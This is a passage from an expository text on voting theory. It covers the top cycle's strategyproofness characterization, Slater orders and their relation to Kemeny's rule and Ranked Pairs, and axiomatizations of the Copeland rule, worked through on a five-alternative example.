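- If X is part of Y, the voter honestly ranks X above the rest of Y. The false ballot cannot have helped X against the rest of Y, so X already beat it under honest voting. Then X was a dominant set smaller than Y, which is impossible.
- If X has members outside Y, the voter honestly ranks these newcomers above all of Y. Yet Y beat them under honest voting, and a false ballot can only have made Y's wins larger. So Y still beats the newcomers, and Y must lie inside X, since a member of Y outside X would lose to them. But then Y is a dominant set smaller than X after the misreport, which is impossible too.

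Brandt and Lederer prove that the top cycle is the only rule that satisfies a certain set of four conditions. For each condition, they also name a rule that fails it but satisfies the other three, so none of the four is redundant.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that fails only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwiseness | The result depends only on the margins. | Return every alternative that some voter ranks first. |
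| Strategyproofness | No voter gains, in Fishburn's sense, by misreporting. | The Borda rule |
| Set non-imposition | Every nonempty set of alternatives is the result for some profile. | Return the Condorcet winner, or all alternatives if there is none. |
| Homogeneity | Replacing every voter by the same number of copies leaves the result unchanged. | The top cycle, with every margin of 1 treated as a tie |

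To prove uniqueness, Brandt and Lederer first work out what strategyproofness implies for the margins. Adding two voters with opposite rankings does not change the result of a pairwise rule, so statements about individual ballots can be translated into statements about margins. One such statement is that rearranging the losing alternatives never affects the result. They then show that the rule returns a single winner exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and that its result always contains the top cycle. From this they derive that the result is always a dominant set, and that the rule is *robust*: if its result for one profile is also dominant in a second profile, its result for the second contains nothing outside that set.

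Let D be the smallest dominant set for some profile, and suppose a robust rule of this kind returns a larger dominant set. By set non-imposition, the rule returns D for some other profile. Since D is also dominant in the original profile, robustness requires the result there to lie inside D, a contradiction. So the rule always returns the smallest dominant set.

The theorem shows that a strategyproof pairwise rule cannot use the sizes of the majorities, though pairwise rules in general may. This is an argument for looking only at who beats whom, for which the main argument until now was simplicity.

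The theorem assumes that the number of voters can vary and can be even. With an odd number of strict voters, the top cycle never has exactly two members, so it does not satisfy set non-imposition. The characterization can be repaired for five or more alternatives. Brandt and Lederer show that, even without tied pairs, robust dominant-set rules are then the only strategyproof rules that are pairwise and homogeneous, treat all alternatives alike, and let each alternative win alone for some profile. The short last step of the proof then works if set non-imposition applies only to sets that do not have two members. With four or fewer alternatives and no ties, the rule that returns all alternatives not covered by another is also strategyproof. If the number of voters is fixed, a unanimous preference always has the same majority margin, so a pairwise rule can detect it. The rule that returns every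 alternative not unanimously ranked below another then also meets all the conditions.

How much protection the result offers depends on Fishburn's comparison. In the example, voter 3 has the ranking d a b c e. If she reports d b a c e instead, b beats a and becomes the Condorcet winner, and the top cycle shrinks from {a, b, c, d} to {b}. She loses the chance of getting d or a but no longer risks c. Fishburn's comparison ranks neither set above the other, so this does not count as a successful manipulation. If the final choice were a lottery among the four and she thought c far worse than the others, she would have good reason to misreport. Earlier theorems that extended the Gibbard–Satterthwaite result to sets of winners counted some such cases as manipulation. For instance, they assumed that a voter with the ranking a b c would misreport to replace {a, c} by {b}. Stephen Ching and Lin Zhou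 required the honest result to be comparable with, and at least as good as, every result a voter could bring about. Only dictatorships and rules with a constant result satisfy that.

### An alternative that every voter ranks below another

The most common objection to the top cycle is that it can include alternatives such as c, which all three voters rank below b. The closure nevertheless ties b and c. Such a case needs at least four alternatives, as does the chain that overrules everyone.

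For a ranking, the defect follows from the weak-majority constraint. Since b and c lie on a common majority cycle, no weak order can satisfy the constraint and put b above c. A group that adopts the constraint must accept turning a 3–0 majority into a tie to avoid reversing any 2–1 majority. This is hard to justify by the size of the majorities, which the constraint ignores.

If the group only needs winners, it can first delete every alternative that all voters rank below some other one, and then take the top cycle of what remains. In the example this deletes c and e and leaves the cycle a, b, d, so the winners are {a, b, d}. Brandt and Lederer point out that this rule, which Bordes had already considered, is still strategyproof. It is not pairwise, because with a variable electorate the margins alone do not determine which preferences are unanimous. Reversing the two steps gives the same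 winners in the example, but the resulting rule can be manipulated. Felix Brandt and Christian Geist proved in 2016, with the help of a computer, that no rule based only on who beats whom can both be strategyproof in Fishburn's sense and always exclude every alternative that all voters rank below some other one.

Brandt and Lederer consider the defect tolerable because unanimous preferences become rare as the electorate grows, and because most real elections have a Condorcet winner, in which case the top cycle contains only that winner. This is a good reply for large elections but a poor one for a committee of three. They also show that the top cycle satisfies a weaker form of efficiency, which requires that no other set be preferred to it by all voters in Fishburn's sense. In the example, voter 1 does not prefer {a, b, d} to {a, b, c, d}, since she ranks d below c.

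### How large the top cycle becomes

The top cycle can also include every alternative. If the majority relation is transitive except that the bottom alternative beats the top one, a cycle runs through all the alternatives, and the transitive closure ranks them all as tied.

With many alternatives, the top cycle typically contains all of them if majority results are random. When all tournaments are equally likely, the probability of this is 53% for five alternatives and about 96% for ten. John Moon and Leo Moser proved in 1962 that the chance of excluding anything falls exponentially as the number of alternatives grows. Saile and Suksompong (2018), in *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*, show that a similar result holds when each pair has its own probabilities, as long as the weaker side's chance is at least p and the results are independent. As the number of alternatives m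 grows, the top cycle still almost certainly contains all of them if p shrinks more slowly than 1/m. Even the strongest alternative faces so many opponents that it almost surely loses to at least one. If there are 100 alternatives and each of the other 99 has a 5% chance of beating the strongest, the strongest wins every comparison with a probability of only 0.6%.

Independence is a strong assumption for elections, though, because each voter's ranking affects several pairwise results at once. Saile and Suksompong acknowledge that Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig found most such rules far more selective under more realistic models of voters' preferences and in data from real elections.

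In some settings the problem does not come from an artificial model of randomness. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (Brandt, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how to assign n houses to n people, one each, when every person has a strict ranking of the houses. The alternatives are the n! possible assignments, and each person compares two assignments only by the house they receive. People are therefore indifferent between many assignments, so ties occur even when n is odd. A tie counts as a step in both directions in a path.

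They prove that for five or more people the top cycle contains 1, 2, n! − 2, n! − 1 or all n! assignments. It has one member when everyone has a different favourite house. It has two when two people share the same first and second choices and the others all have different favourites outside those two houses. In every other case it leaves out at most two assignments. With five people, the top cycle therefore contains 1, 2, 118, 119 or all 120 assignments. If the five rank the houses at random, the chance that it has just one or two members is about 6%.

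Brandt and colleagues describe a way of assigning houses to seven people in which several get the house they like least. Another assignment would be better for some people and worse for none, yet this one still belongs to the top cycle. A series of majority votes leads from it to any other assignment, and each vote makes a few people slightly worse off while giving others much better houses. In this setting, a group that will never reverse a majority usually has to treat almost all assignments as equally good. Choosing only the assignments that no other covers is much more selective. In a complete count for five people, the most common number of winners was two.

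## Slater orders: the strict rankings that reverse the fewest majorities

The top cycle avoids reversals by accepting ties, often many of them. Some groups cannot work with ties. For example, a panel that will fill posts from a list of candidates as money becomes available needs to know who comes next. If the majority relation has a cycle, a strict ranking must reverse at least one majority, and an obvious aim is to reverse as few as possible.

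A *Slater order* is a strict ranking with the fewest reversals, and a *Slater winner* is an alternative at the top of a Slater order. *Slater's rule* returns all Slater orders when used as a social preference function, and all Slater winners when used as a voting rule.

### Inconsistent choices in an experiment

Patrick Slater published the idea in 1961, in a paper about psychological experiments. As Nurmi (2014) explains in *Are We Done with Preference Rankings?*, an experimenter shows a subject m objects two at a time, and the subject chooses one from each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Slater wanted to know how close these choices come to following a ranking of the objects. He measured this by the smallest number of choices that would have to change for all of them to fit some ranking. Psychologists call this number Slater's i, and the rankings that attain it "nearest adjoining orders".

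The dominant method at the time was to count three-cycles, as Kendall and Babington Smith had done. This count can differ widely from Slater's i. Suppose a subject judges ten objects by size and makes one mistake, choosing the smallest over the largest. That mistake creates eight three-cycles, one with each of the other objects, but Slater's i is 1. Slater's i can also be 0 when the subject has made a mistake. If the subject confuses only two objects that are next to each other in size, the answers still fit a ranking.

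In voting, the majority results take the place of the subject's choices. Nothing else in the method changes.

### Removing results until no cycle remains

Slater orders have a second description, which makes them easier to find by hand. **The fewest reversals in any strict ranking equal the smallest number of majority results whose removal leaves no cycle.**

Removing the results that a strict ranking reverses leaves no cycle, because in every remaining result the winner stands above the loser. Conversely, if removing some set of results leaves no cycle, then some alternative loses none of the remaining comparisons. Putting that alternative on top, deleting it and repeating with the others produces a strict ranking that agrees with every remaining result, so the ranking reverses only results from the removed set.

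Graph theorists call a set of results whose removal leaves no cycle a *feedback arc set*. If no two cycles in a collection share a result, a strict ranking must reverse at least one result in each, so the number of reversals is at least the number of cycles in the collection. Finding a smallest feedback arc set is computationally hard in general, but small cases are manageable.

All three cycles in the example contain d's win over a. The other nine results fit the ranking a b c d e, so reversing that one result removes every cycle. Reversing any other single result would leave a cycle, because the two three-cycles share only d's win over a. So a b c d e is the only Slater order and a is the only Slater winner.

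*Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021) defines the *Slater score* of an alternative as the fewest majorities reversed by any ranking that puts it on top. Comparing these scores shows how far each alternative is from winning. The score is the sum of two numbers. The first is how many alternatives beat the one on top, since the ranking reverses each of those majorities. The second is the fewest reversals possible in ranking the remaining alternatives, which a Slater order for them alone achieves.

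| On top | Losses | Three-cycles among the others | Slater score | Best rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 (to d) | none | 1 | a b c d e |
| b | 1 (to a) | a, c, d | 2 | b a c d e, b c d a e, b d a c e |
| c | 2 (to a, b) | a, b, d | 3 | c a b d e, c b d a e, c d a b e |
| d | 2 (to b, c) | none | 2 | d a b c e |
| e | 4 | a, b, d and a, c, d | 5 | e a b c d |

Alternatives a and b each have three wins and one loss, so ranking either first reverses one majority. Every cycle passes through a, so the other alternatives have no cycles among them once a is ranked first. If b is ranked first, the cycle a, c, d remains and requires another reversal.

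### Majority chains with a strong top

Every Slater order is a majority chain, because if an alternative lost to the one directly below it, swapping the two would remove one reversal and add none. Slater orders therefore belong to the Condorcet set, and Slater's rule selects the members of that set that agree with the majority on the most pairs. Of the five chains in the example, a b c d e has one reversal, c d a b e has three, and the others have two.

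Like every chain, a Slater order keeps the levels of the transitive closure in their places and ranks the alternatives within each level.

The top alternative of a Slater order also beats at least half of the others. Suppose it has w wins and l losses. Ranking it first reverses its l losses, while moving it to the bottom and keeping the rest of the ranking unchanged would reverse its w wins instead. Since a Slater order has the fewest possible reversals, l cannot exceed w. By the same argument, the bottom alternative loses to at least half of the others.

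This guarantee does not hold for majority chains in general. Suppose there are ten alternatives, and each beats all those after it, except that the last beats the first. The ranking that starts with the last alternative and then lists the other nine in order is a majority chain, although its top alternative has one win and eight losses. Moving the top alternative to the bottom cuts the number of reversed majorities from eight to one.

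However, an alternative that beats half of the others is not necessarily a Slater winner. In the example, b beats three of its four rivals, but ranking it first requires reversing two majorities.

### Comparison with Kemeny's rule

Kemeny's rule picks the rankings with the smallest *Kemeny total*, the number of times a voter disagrees with the ranking about a pair. French work on the subject calls these rankings "median orders", and Charon, Hudry and Woirgard (1996) survey them together with Slater orders in *Ordres médians et ordres de Slater des tournois*.

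The two rules are closely related. Consider a pair that the majority decides by a certain margin. If the ranking follows the majority, the minority disagrees with it. If the ranking reverses the majority, the number of voters who disagree is larger by exactly the margin. Adding up all pairs gives

$$\text{Kemeny total} = \text{sum of all minorities} + \text{sum of the margins of the reversed majorities}.$$

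Madarasi (2026) proves this identity in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*. The sum of the minorities is the same for every ranking, so Kemeny's rule minimizes the sum of the margins of the majorities it reverses, while Slater's rule minimizes the number of those majorities. In the example, five pairs have one dissenter each, so the minorities add up to 5. The ranking a b c d e reverses one majority with margin 1, for a total of 5 + 1 = 6. The ranking c d a b e reverses three majorities with margins 1, 1 and 3, for a total of 5 + 5 = 10.

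Now suppose that q voters decide every pair by the same margin D. Each minority then has (q − D)/2 members, and with m alternatives

$$\text{Kemeny total} = \frac{q-D}{2}\cdot\frac{m(m-1)}{2} + D \cdot \text{reversals}.$$

The first term does not depend on the ranking and D is positive, so the rankings with the smallest total are exactly the Slater orders. When three voters split every pair 2 to 1, q is 3 and D is 1, so the total is the number of pairs plus the number of reversals. This happens in the example if only a, b and d are available. The rankings a b d, b d a and d a b have one reversal each and a total of 4, and the other three rankings have two reversals each and a total of 5.

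McGarvey's construction also gives every pair a margin of 2, so every tournament is the majority relation of some electorate for which Slater's and Kemeny's rules agree. Applying Slater's rule to a tournament is equivalent to applying Kemeny's rule to this artificial electorate.

Slater's and Kemeny's rules can give different rankings for other electorates. Suppose 101 voters hold the three rankings of the example, with 3 for a b c d e, 50 for b c d a e and 48 for d a b c e. All ten majority results stay the same, so a b c d e is still the only Slater order. It reverses d's win over a, which is now 98 to 3. Kemeny's rule returns b c d a e, which reverses a's wins over b and c, both by 51 to 50.

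Nurmi thinks the method should not include the majority step. Slater compared rankings with the choices of individuals, and Nurmi proposes doing the same for a group by adding up the distances between a ranking and each member's pairwise choices. This allows members' choices to be cyclic, which Nurmi regards as reasonable when different criteria decide different pairs. If all members have rankings, as in this setting, the proposal gives the same results as Kemeny's rule.

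Nurmi's example has 11 people, who prefer x to y by 9 to 2, y to z by 9 to 2, and z to x by 6 to 5. The majority version leaves x y z, y z x and z x y tied. Under the individual version x y z wins, because it goes against only 10 individual choices and every other ranking goes against at least 16. Nurmi's individual version may well be closer to Slater's paper, but it needs each person's answers, while the majority version needs only the majority preference for each pair.

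### From Slater to Ranked Pairs

Counting reversals and adding up their margins are two points on a scale. Aazami and Bray (2025), in *p-Orderings*, choose a number p greater than 0, raise the margin of every reversed majority to the power p, and add the results:

$$S_p(\text{ranking}) = \sum_{\text{reversed majorities}} (\text{margin})^p.$$

A *p-ordering* is a ranking that makes this sum as small as possible. Kemeny's rule minimizes the sum for p = 1. As p approaches 0, every term approaches 1 and the sum approaches the number of reversals, so for small enough p every p-ordering is a Slater order. If there are several Slater orders, only those with the smallest product of reversed margins can be p-orderings for small positive p, so some Slater orders may be excluded. In Nurmi's example, only x y z is a p-ordering for small p, because it reverses a margin of 1 while the other two Slater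 orders reverse a margin of 7.

As p grows, the largest reversed margin matters more. Aazami and Bray prove that if all margins are different, then for all sufficiently large p the p-ordering is the ranking produced by *Ranked Pairs*, a rule that Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987. Ranked Pairs applies sequential majority voting to the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest. The proof takes p so large that the pth power of each margin exceeds the sum of the pth powers of all smaller margins. Keeping a majority then counts for more than keeping all the smaller ones together, so the best ranking is the one that Ranked Pairs constructs.

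The three rules can give three different answers even with four alternatives. Suppose a, b, c and d have the same majority results as in the example, with margins of 21 for d over a, 15 for b over c, 9 for a over b, 7 for b over d, 5 for c over d, and 1 for a over c. These margins can occur with 55 voters, of whom one ranks a b c d and the other 54 form 27 of McGarvey's pairs, each of which shifts one margin by 2 and leaves the others alone. The swapping argument works for every p, so only the five majority chains need checking.

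| Ranking | Reversed margins | Number | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b c d | 21 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| b c d a | 9, 1 | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| b d a c | 9, 5 | 2 | 14 | 9 |
| d a b c | 7, 5 | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| c d a b | 15, 7, 1 | 3 | 23 | 15 |

Slater's rule selects a b c d, Kemeny's rule b c d a, and Ranked Pairs d a b c. The p-ordering changes at about p = 0.41 and again at about p = 1.69. In the electorate of 101 voters, a b c d e is the p-ordering only up to about p = 0.15. For larger p, 95^p exceeds 2, the total for reversing two margins of 1.

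Aazami and Bray explain why the margins should enter as powers and not, say, as logarithms. They replace the power by an unknown continuous function of the margin. They require that it depend only on the size of the margin and never decrease as the margin grows, and that multiplying all margins by the same number multiply all its values by a common factor. The last condition reflects the idea that replacing every voter by ten copies should not change the ranking. The only functions that meet these conditions are constant multiples of powers with an exponent of at least 0. An exponent of 0 gives Slater's rule. The theorem leaves only the exponent p to be chosen and does not favor any value.

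### The case for counting each pair once

Conitzer (2005), in *Computing Slater Rankings Using Similarities Among Candidates*, calls Slater's rule arguably the most straightforward way to deal with cycles. The group would like to follow every majority, and a Slater order comes as close to this as a strict ranking can, counting each pair equally. Equal counting is justified if the group knows only who beats whom, because fixed weights on the pairs must then be equal to treat all alternatives alike.

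A Slater winner x is still a Slater winner after it moves up on some ballots. The move can turn some of x's losses into wins, but it changes no result between other alternatives. Each loss that becomes a win removes one reversal from every ranking with x on top and at most one from any other ranking, so some ranking with x on top still has the fewest reversals.

If the top or bottom alternative in a Slater order drops out, the rest of the ranking remains optimal for the remaining alternatives, as Aazami and Bray show for all p-orderings. A panel whose top-ranked candidate declines an offer can therefore move down the list. In the example, b c d e is the Slater order for the four alternatives other than a.

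### Majorities of different sizes

Slater's rule counts a 2-to-1 majority as much as a unanimous one. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, object to this loss of information. They developed their method for decisions about treating cancer of the larynx, in which one judge compares each pair an odd number of times. A common practice was to take the majority answer for each pair and pick some nearest adjoining order. Maas and colleagues instead start with the answers that never changed and add the others from the most to the least stable, leaving out any that conflict with earlier ones. If the answers that never changed already form a cycle, their method stops, because the judge's preferences may really be cyclic.

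When voters have rankings, a Slater order never reverses a unanimous majority, so the objection is less damaging than it sounds. More generally, if x covers y, meaning that x beats y and everything that y beats, then every Slater order puts x above y. If a Slater order had y above x, exchanging the two would correct that pair. For any z between them, the exchange would create a reversal with x if z beats x, and with y if y beats z. But in the first case z also beats y, and in the second x also beats z, so each new reversal would replace an old one. The exchange would therefore lower the total number of reversals, which is impossible for a Slater order. This result excludes chains such as c d a b e, which puts c above b although all three voters prefer b to c.

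This protection requires unanimity. If one of the 101 voters ranks a b c d e and the other two rankings have 50 supporters each, all majority results remain the same, and the only Slater order reverses a majority of 100 to 1. It is hard to see why a group that knows the margins should accept this. The objection does not apply when only the winner of each comparison is known, because a panel recorded only its verdicts or two teams played only once.

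### Tied Slater orders

Many tournaments have more than one Slater order. A single three-cycle has three Slater orders. If a tournament consists of several three-cycles, and every member of a higher cycle beats every member of a lower one, each cycle can be ordered in three ways, which gives 27 Slater orders for nine alternatives and 243 for fifteen. A tournament has at most as many Slater orders as majority chains, and *Slater orders and Hamiltonian paths of tournaments* uses the largest possible number of chains to bound the largest possible number of Slater orders.

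An alternative can be first in one Slater order and last in another for the same majority relation. Nurmi reports an example by Stob with seven alternatives and exactly two Slater orders, which differ only in whether alternative B comes first or last.

Among seven alternatives A to G, B beats A, C and D but loses to E, F and G, and G beats C. In all other pairs the alphabetically earlier alternative wins. The rankings BACDEFG and ACDEFGB each reverse four majorities. No ranking reverses fewer, because every ranking must reverse at least one majority in each of the cycles BAE, BCF, BDG and CEG, and no two of these cycles share a majority. Both rankings are therefore Slater orders.

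Nurmi finds it bizarre that the same alternative can be first in one Slater order and last in another. This happens when a Slater winner beats exactly half of the others, because moving it from the top to the bottom then leaves the number of reversals unchanged. B beats the three strongest of the others and loses to the three weakest, so the majority results do not settle where it belongs. Putting it in the middle as a compromise would reverse all six of its results instead of three.

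A group that knows the margins can break many ties between Slater orders by choosing the one whose reversed majorities have the smallest total margin, but Slater's rule was meant to work without margins.

Ties also let voters manipulate the result. In the example, suppose voter 2, whose ranking is b c d a e, reports b d c a e instead. Then d beats c, and a, b, d is the only three-cycle left. The Slater winners are now a, b and d instead of a alone. Voter 2 ranks a below b and d, so she prefers this result in Fishburn's sense. Slater's rule lacks the protection against false ballots that the top cycle offers.

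### Similar alternatives

In the example, all three voters rank c directly below b, so c is a near-copy of b. Without c, a beats b, b beats d and d beats a, so all three are Slater winners. Adding c makes a the only winner, even though no voter prefers c to b.

Conitzer calls a set of alternatives similar if all its members have the same results against every alternative outside the set, and he proves that some Slater order keeps the members of such a set together. One can therefore replace the set with a single alternative whose results count as many times as the set has members. Merging b and c gives a three-cycle in which a's win over the pair and the pair's win over d count twice and d's win over a counts once. Reversing d's win over a breaks the cycle with the fewest reversals, so a comes first.

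Adding two near-copies of a changes the Slater winner again, from a to d. Suppose every voter ranks a′ and a″ directly below a. Now d beats the three versions of a, which gives three majorities, b and c beat d, which gives two, and the three versions of a beat b and c, which gives six. Putting d above b and c breaks the cycle with the fewest reversals, so d is the only Slater winner.

Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, study rules that resist such effects. They use Tideman's stricter notion of *clones*, alternatives that every voter ranks together with no other alternative between them. Tideman recalled winning a grade-school election after nominating his opponent's best friend. Ranked Pairs is immune to clones if one voter's ballot breaks ties between margins, so the two ends of the family of p-orderings differ in this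 respect too.

Berker and colleagues also give a general repair. It merges each set of clones into one alternative, applies the rule to the merged alternatives, and then applies the rule again within each winning set. In the example, Slater's rule is then applied with b and c merged, so a, b and d all win, with or without the copies of a. However, b and c stop being clones if even one voter places d between them. A winner can also lose by gaining support, because changes in the ballots can change which alternatives count as clones.

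Slater's rule counts wins over similar alternatives separately, and how much this matters depends on where the alternatives come from. If the options are a fixed list of building sites, a's wins over two similar sites may reasonably count as two wins. If anyone can nominate candidates, people can help their own candidate by nominating near-copies of a rival it beats.

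## The Copeland rule: counting majority wins

The Copeland rule counts each alternative's wins, whereas Slater's rule compares whole rankings. With no tied pairs, the *Copeland score* of an alternative is the number of alternatives it beats. The *Copeland winners* are the alternatives with the highest score, and the *Copeland ranking* is the weak order of all alternatives by score. In the example, a and b score 3, c and d score 2, and e scores 0, so a and b are the Copeland winners and the ranking has the levels {a, b}, {c, d} and {e}.

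The Majorcan philosopher Ramon Llull described an election method of this kind in 1299. The rule is named after Arthur Copeland, who proposed it independently in 1951 in an unpublished University of Michigan seminar paper, *A "Reasonable" Social Welfare Function*. By then, chess tournaments had been ranking players by the same count for about a century.

The usual argument for the Copeland rule is that anyone can understand it, but three other approaches also lead to counting wins. A group can look for the best ranking that singles out one winner, for the best numerical approximation to a transitive relation, or for a rule that meets certain axioms.

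### One alternative above all the rest

A group that needs only a winner can restrict itself to rankings that put one alternative on top and tie all the others below it. Zwicker (2018), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, calls these rankings univalent orders. There are m of them for m alternatives, and the group can choose the one that agrees with the majority on the most pairs.

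A ranking that puts x alone on top and ties all the other alternatives orders only the m − 1 pairs that contain x. It agrees with the majority on x's wins and reverses the majority on x's losses. The number of tied pairs is the same whichever alternative is on top, so the penalty for ties doesn't affect which of these rankings is best. The best ones have a Copeland winner on top.

If each pair is weighted by its margin, the same search finds the alternative with the largest sum of margins, which is the Borda winner. Zwicker obtains the Borda rule this way, by applying Kemeny's rule and allowing only univalent orders as results. Copeland's rule is thus related to Borda's as Slater's is to Kemeny's.

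The number of x's losses is also the smallest number of majority results that would have to change for x to become a Condorcet winner. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method for Final Four and Final Five elections*, credits this observation to Christian Klamler. The table lists each alternative's losses beside its Slater score, which is the number of losses plus the fewest reversals needed to rank the remaining alternatives.

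| Alternative | Beats | Copeland score | Results to change | Slater score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, e | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| b | c, d, e | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| c | d, e | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| d | a, e | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| e | none | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Slater's rule separates a from b because the cycle a, c, d remains when b is on top. The Copeland rule ignores that cycle because it does not take into account how the losers should be ranked.

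*Distance Rationalization of Social Rules* (Hadjibeyli and Wilson, 2016) derives both the Copeland rule and Slater's rule from one scheme, which starts from elections whose outcome is beyond dispute and gives every other election the outcome of the nearest undisputed one. Here the distance between two elections is the number of pairs of alternatives whose majority winner differs. The scheme yields the Copeland rule if the undisputed elections are those with a Condorcet winner, and Slater's rule if they are those whose majority relation is a full ranking.

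As Holliday points out, the scheme depends on how one measures distance. One could instead count the voters who would have to join the election to make x a Condorcet winner. H. Peyton Young showed in 1977 that this leads to the *minimax* rule, which elects the alternative whose largest loss is smallest. For example, in the electorate of 101 voters where 49 rank a b c d e, 3 rank b c d a e, and 49 rank d a b c e, reversing one majority result would make either a or b a Condorcet winner. But a loses to d by only 3 votes, so four new voters who rank a first would be enough to make it a Condorcet winner, while b loses to a by 95 and would need 96. Counting results is the natural measure only when a group has decided to ignore margins or never knew them.

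### Transitivity in numbers

Another route to the rule replaces transitivity by an equation. Write r(x, y) = 1 if x beats y and r(x, y) = −1 if y beats x. If the results measured differences in strength, they would add up along a path:

$$r(x,y) + r(y,z) = r(x,z).$$

This holds for all triples exactly when there are scores s with r(x, y) = s(x) − s(y) for every pair. Results of 1 and −1 can never satisfy it, because the left side is even and the right side is odd. Even a transitive majority relation fails. The group can still look for the scores whose differences come closest to the results, by minimizing the sum of squared errors

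$$\sum_{\text{pairs } x,y} \bigl(s(x) - s(y) - r(x,y)\bigr)^2.$$

At the minimum, the errors in the pairs that contain x must add up to zero, for each x. Adding a constant to all scores changes nothing, so let the scores sum to zero. The differences s(x) − s(y) over all y then add up to m·s(x), and the results r(x, y) add up to x's wins minus its losses. Hence

$$s(x) = \frac{\text{wins of } x - \text{losses of } x}{m}.$$

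In the example, a and b score 0.4, c and d score 0, and e scores −0.8. Without ties, each alternative's wins and losses add up to m − 1, so ordering by this score is the same as ordering by wins. Fitting the margins instead of the ones and minus ones gives each alternative a score equal to the sum of its margins divided by m, which again produces the Borda ranking.

*Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) uses this kind of fit to rank items such as films from incomplete ratings. It also uses the leftover error to judge how well the scores account for the data. A large error means the data are full of cycles and no ranking is very reliable.

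For majority results, the leftover error turns out to be a familiar quantity. With c three-cycles among m alternatives, the sum of squared errors at the minimum is

$$\frac{(m-1)(m-2)}{6} + \frac{8c}{m}.$$

The formula follows from Kendall and Babington Smith's count, because the error and the number of three-cycles both depend only on the sum of the squared win counts. With five alternatives, the error is 2 if the majority relation is transitive, and each three-cycle adds 1.6. The example has two three-cycles, so its error is 5.2. The maximum is 10, when every alternative wins twice and all the fitted scores are zero.

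A three-cycle gives each of its members one win and one loss, so it cancels out of the scores. More generally, as Zwicker describes, any set of margins splits in exactly one way into a part made of cycles and a part made of differences between scores, and the least-squares fit keeps only the differences. Whether a group should discard the cycles depends on whether it regards them as noise.

### Rubinstein's theorem on rankings

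The economist Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1980 that, among rules that assign a weak order to every tournament on a given set of alternatives, only the Copeland ranking satisfies a certain set of three axioms. His theorem is an early result of this kind, and *Characterizations of scoring methods*, by Chebotarev and Shamis, surveys many others.

- *Anonymity*: if the alternatives exchange names, they exchange places in the ranking accordingly. This excludes breaking ties alphabetically.
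- *Positive responsiveness*: if x stands at least as high as y and one of x's losses becomes a win, then x stands strictly above y. In the example c and d are level, so if c had also beaten a, it would have to stand above d.
- *Independence of irrelevant matches*: the order of x and y depends only on results that involve x or y. Whether a stands above d, for instance, may not depend on who wins between b and c.

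**The Copeland ranking is the only rule that satisfies all three axioms.**

Independence of irrelevant matches is weaker than a related condition in Arrow's theorem. Arrow required the order of x and y to depend only on how voters compare x with y. As Holliday explains, Rubinstein also lets the order depend on how x and y do against the other alternatives, and excludes only the contests between two other alternatives. The transitive closure violates even this condition. It ties b and c because d beats a, and if a had beaten d instead, b would rank above c.

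The proof must first show that alternatives with equal scores are tied in the ranking. In the example, a and b have equal scores. Suppose we reverse c's win over d, which involves neither of them. Then a, b and d form a cycle, all three beat c and e, and c beats e. Renaming a as b, b as d and d as a leaves this tournament unchanged. So if a ranked strictly above b, then b would rank strictly above d, and d strictly above a, which is impossible. For the same reason, b cannot rank strictly above a. Therefore a and b are tied in the altered tournament and, by independence, in the original one.

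The general case works the same way. Suppose x beats y and they have equal scores. Put x, y and all the alternatives that lose to exactly one of them in a circle. The circle always has an odd number of alternatives, 2k + 1, and they can be placed so that each beats the next k once the contests between third alternatives are rearranged. Let every alternative in the circle beat those that lose to both x and y, and lose to those that beat both. Rotating the circle until x reaches y's place leaves the majority relation unchanged, so x and y must be ranked equally.

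Now suppose there are at least three alternatives and x has more wins than y. We can make their scores equal by turning some of x's wins over third alternatives into losses, or some of y's losses to third alternatives into wins. Then x and y rank equally. Undoing these changes one at a time favours x at every step, so positive responsiveness puts x strictly above y from the first step on.

### Henriet's theorem on winners

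Dominique Henriet characterized the Copeland winners in 1985. *An axiomatic derivation of Condorcet-consistent social decision rules* (Yonta Mekuko, Moyouwou and colleagues, 2021) describes his setting, in which a rule receives a set of alternatives with a relation on it and picks winners from every nonempty subset. For a tournament, his axioms amount to the following.

*Neutrality* is Rubinstein's anonymity applied to winners. *Strict monotonicity* requires that if x is a winner and one of its losses becomes a win, x becomes the only winner. *Independence of cycles* requires that reversing every result in a cycle leaves the winners unchanged. Requiring this for three-cycles is enough, because longer cycles can be reversed by reversing three-cycles in turn. In the example, reversing a, c, d and then a, b, c reverses the cycle a, b, c, d, because the result between a and c is reversed twice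 and so ends as it began.

A rule that satisfies independence of cycles can depend only on the scores. If each alternative has the same number of wins in two tournaments, then it has as many wins as losses among the results on which the tournaments differ. Those results therefore split into cycles, and reversing the cycles one after another turns one tournament into the other. The rule must then give both tournaments the same outcome.

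Suppose next that x and y have equal scores. Exchanging their names leaves every score unchanged, so the winners stay the same. But by neutrality the exchange also swaps x and y among the winners, so either both win or neither does. In the example, reversing just the cycle a, b, d makes b beat a, a beat d, and d beat b, which gives the original tournament with the names a and b exchanged.

It remains to show that no winner x can have fewer wins than some other alternative y. If there were such an x, we could turn its losses to third alternatives into wins until it drew level with y. Strict monotonicity would then make x the only winner, which contradicts the previous step because y has the same score. This can fail only if y is a Condorcet winner, since x may then beat everyone except y and still be one win short. In that case we reverse the result between x and y, and monotonicity again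 makes x the only winner. But the reversal has the same effect as exchanging the names x and y, so y must also be a winner, a contradiction.

None of the three axioms is redundant. Breaking Copeland ties alphabetically violates only neutrality. The top cycle violates only strict monotonicity. It satisfies independence of cycles because every cycle lies within one level of the transitive closure, and reversing the cycle does not change the levels. Breaking Copeland ties in favour of the alternative whose defeated rivals have the most wins in total violates only independence of cycles. This rule elects a in the example, but b once the cycle a, b, d is reversed.

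Someone who thinks it matters which opponents an alternative beats will reject independence of cycles, because the axiom is equivalent to looking only at scores. Rubinstein's theorem is more persuasive because none of its axioms involves scores or cycles, and each can be defended without reference to the Copeland rule.

### A reversed majority

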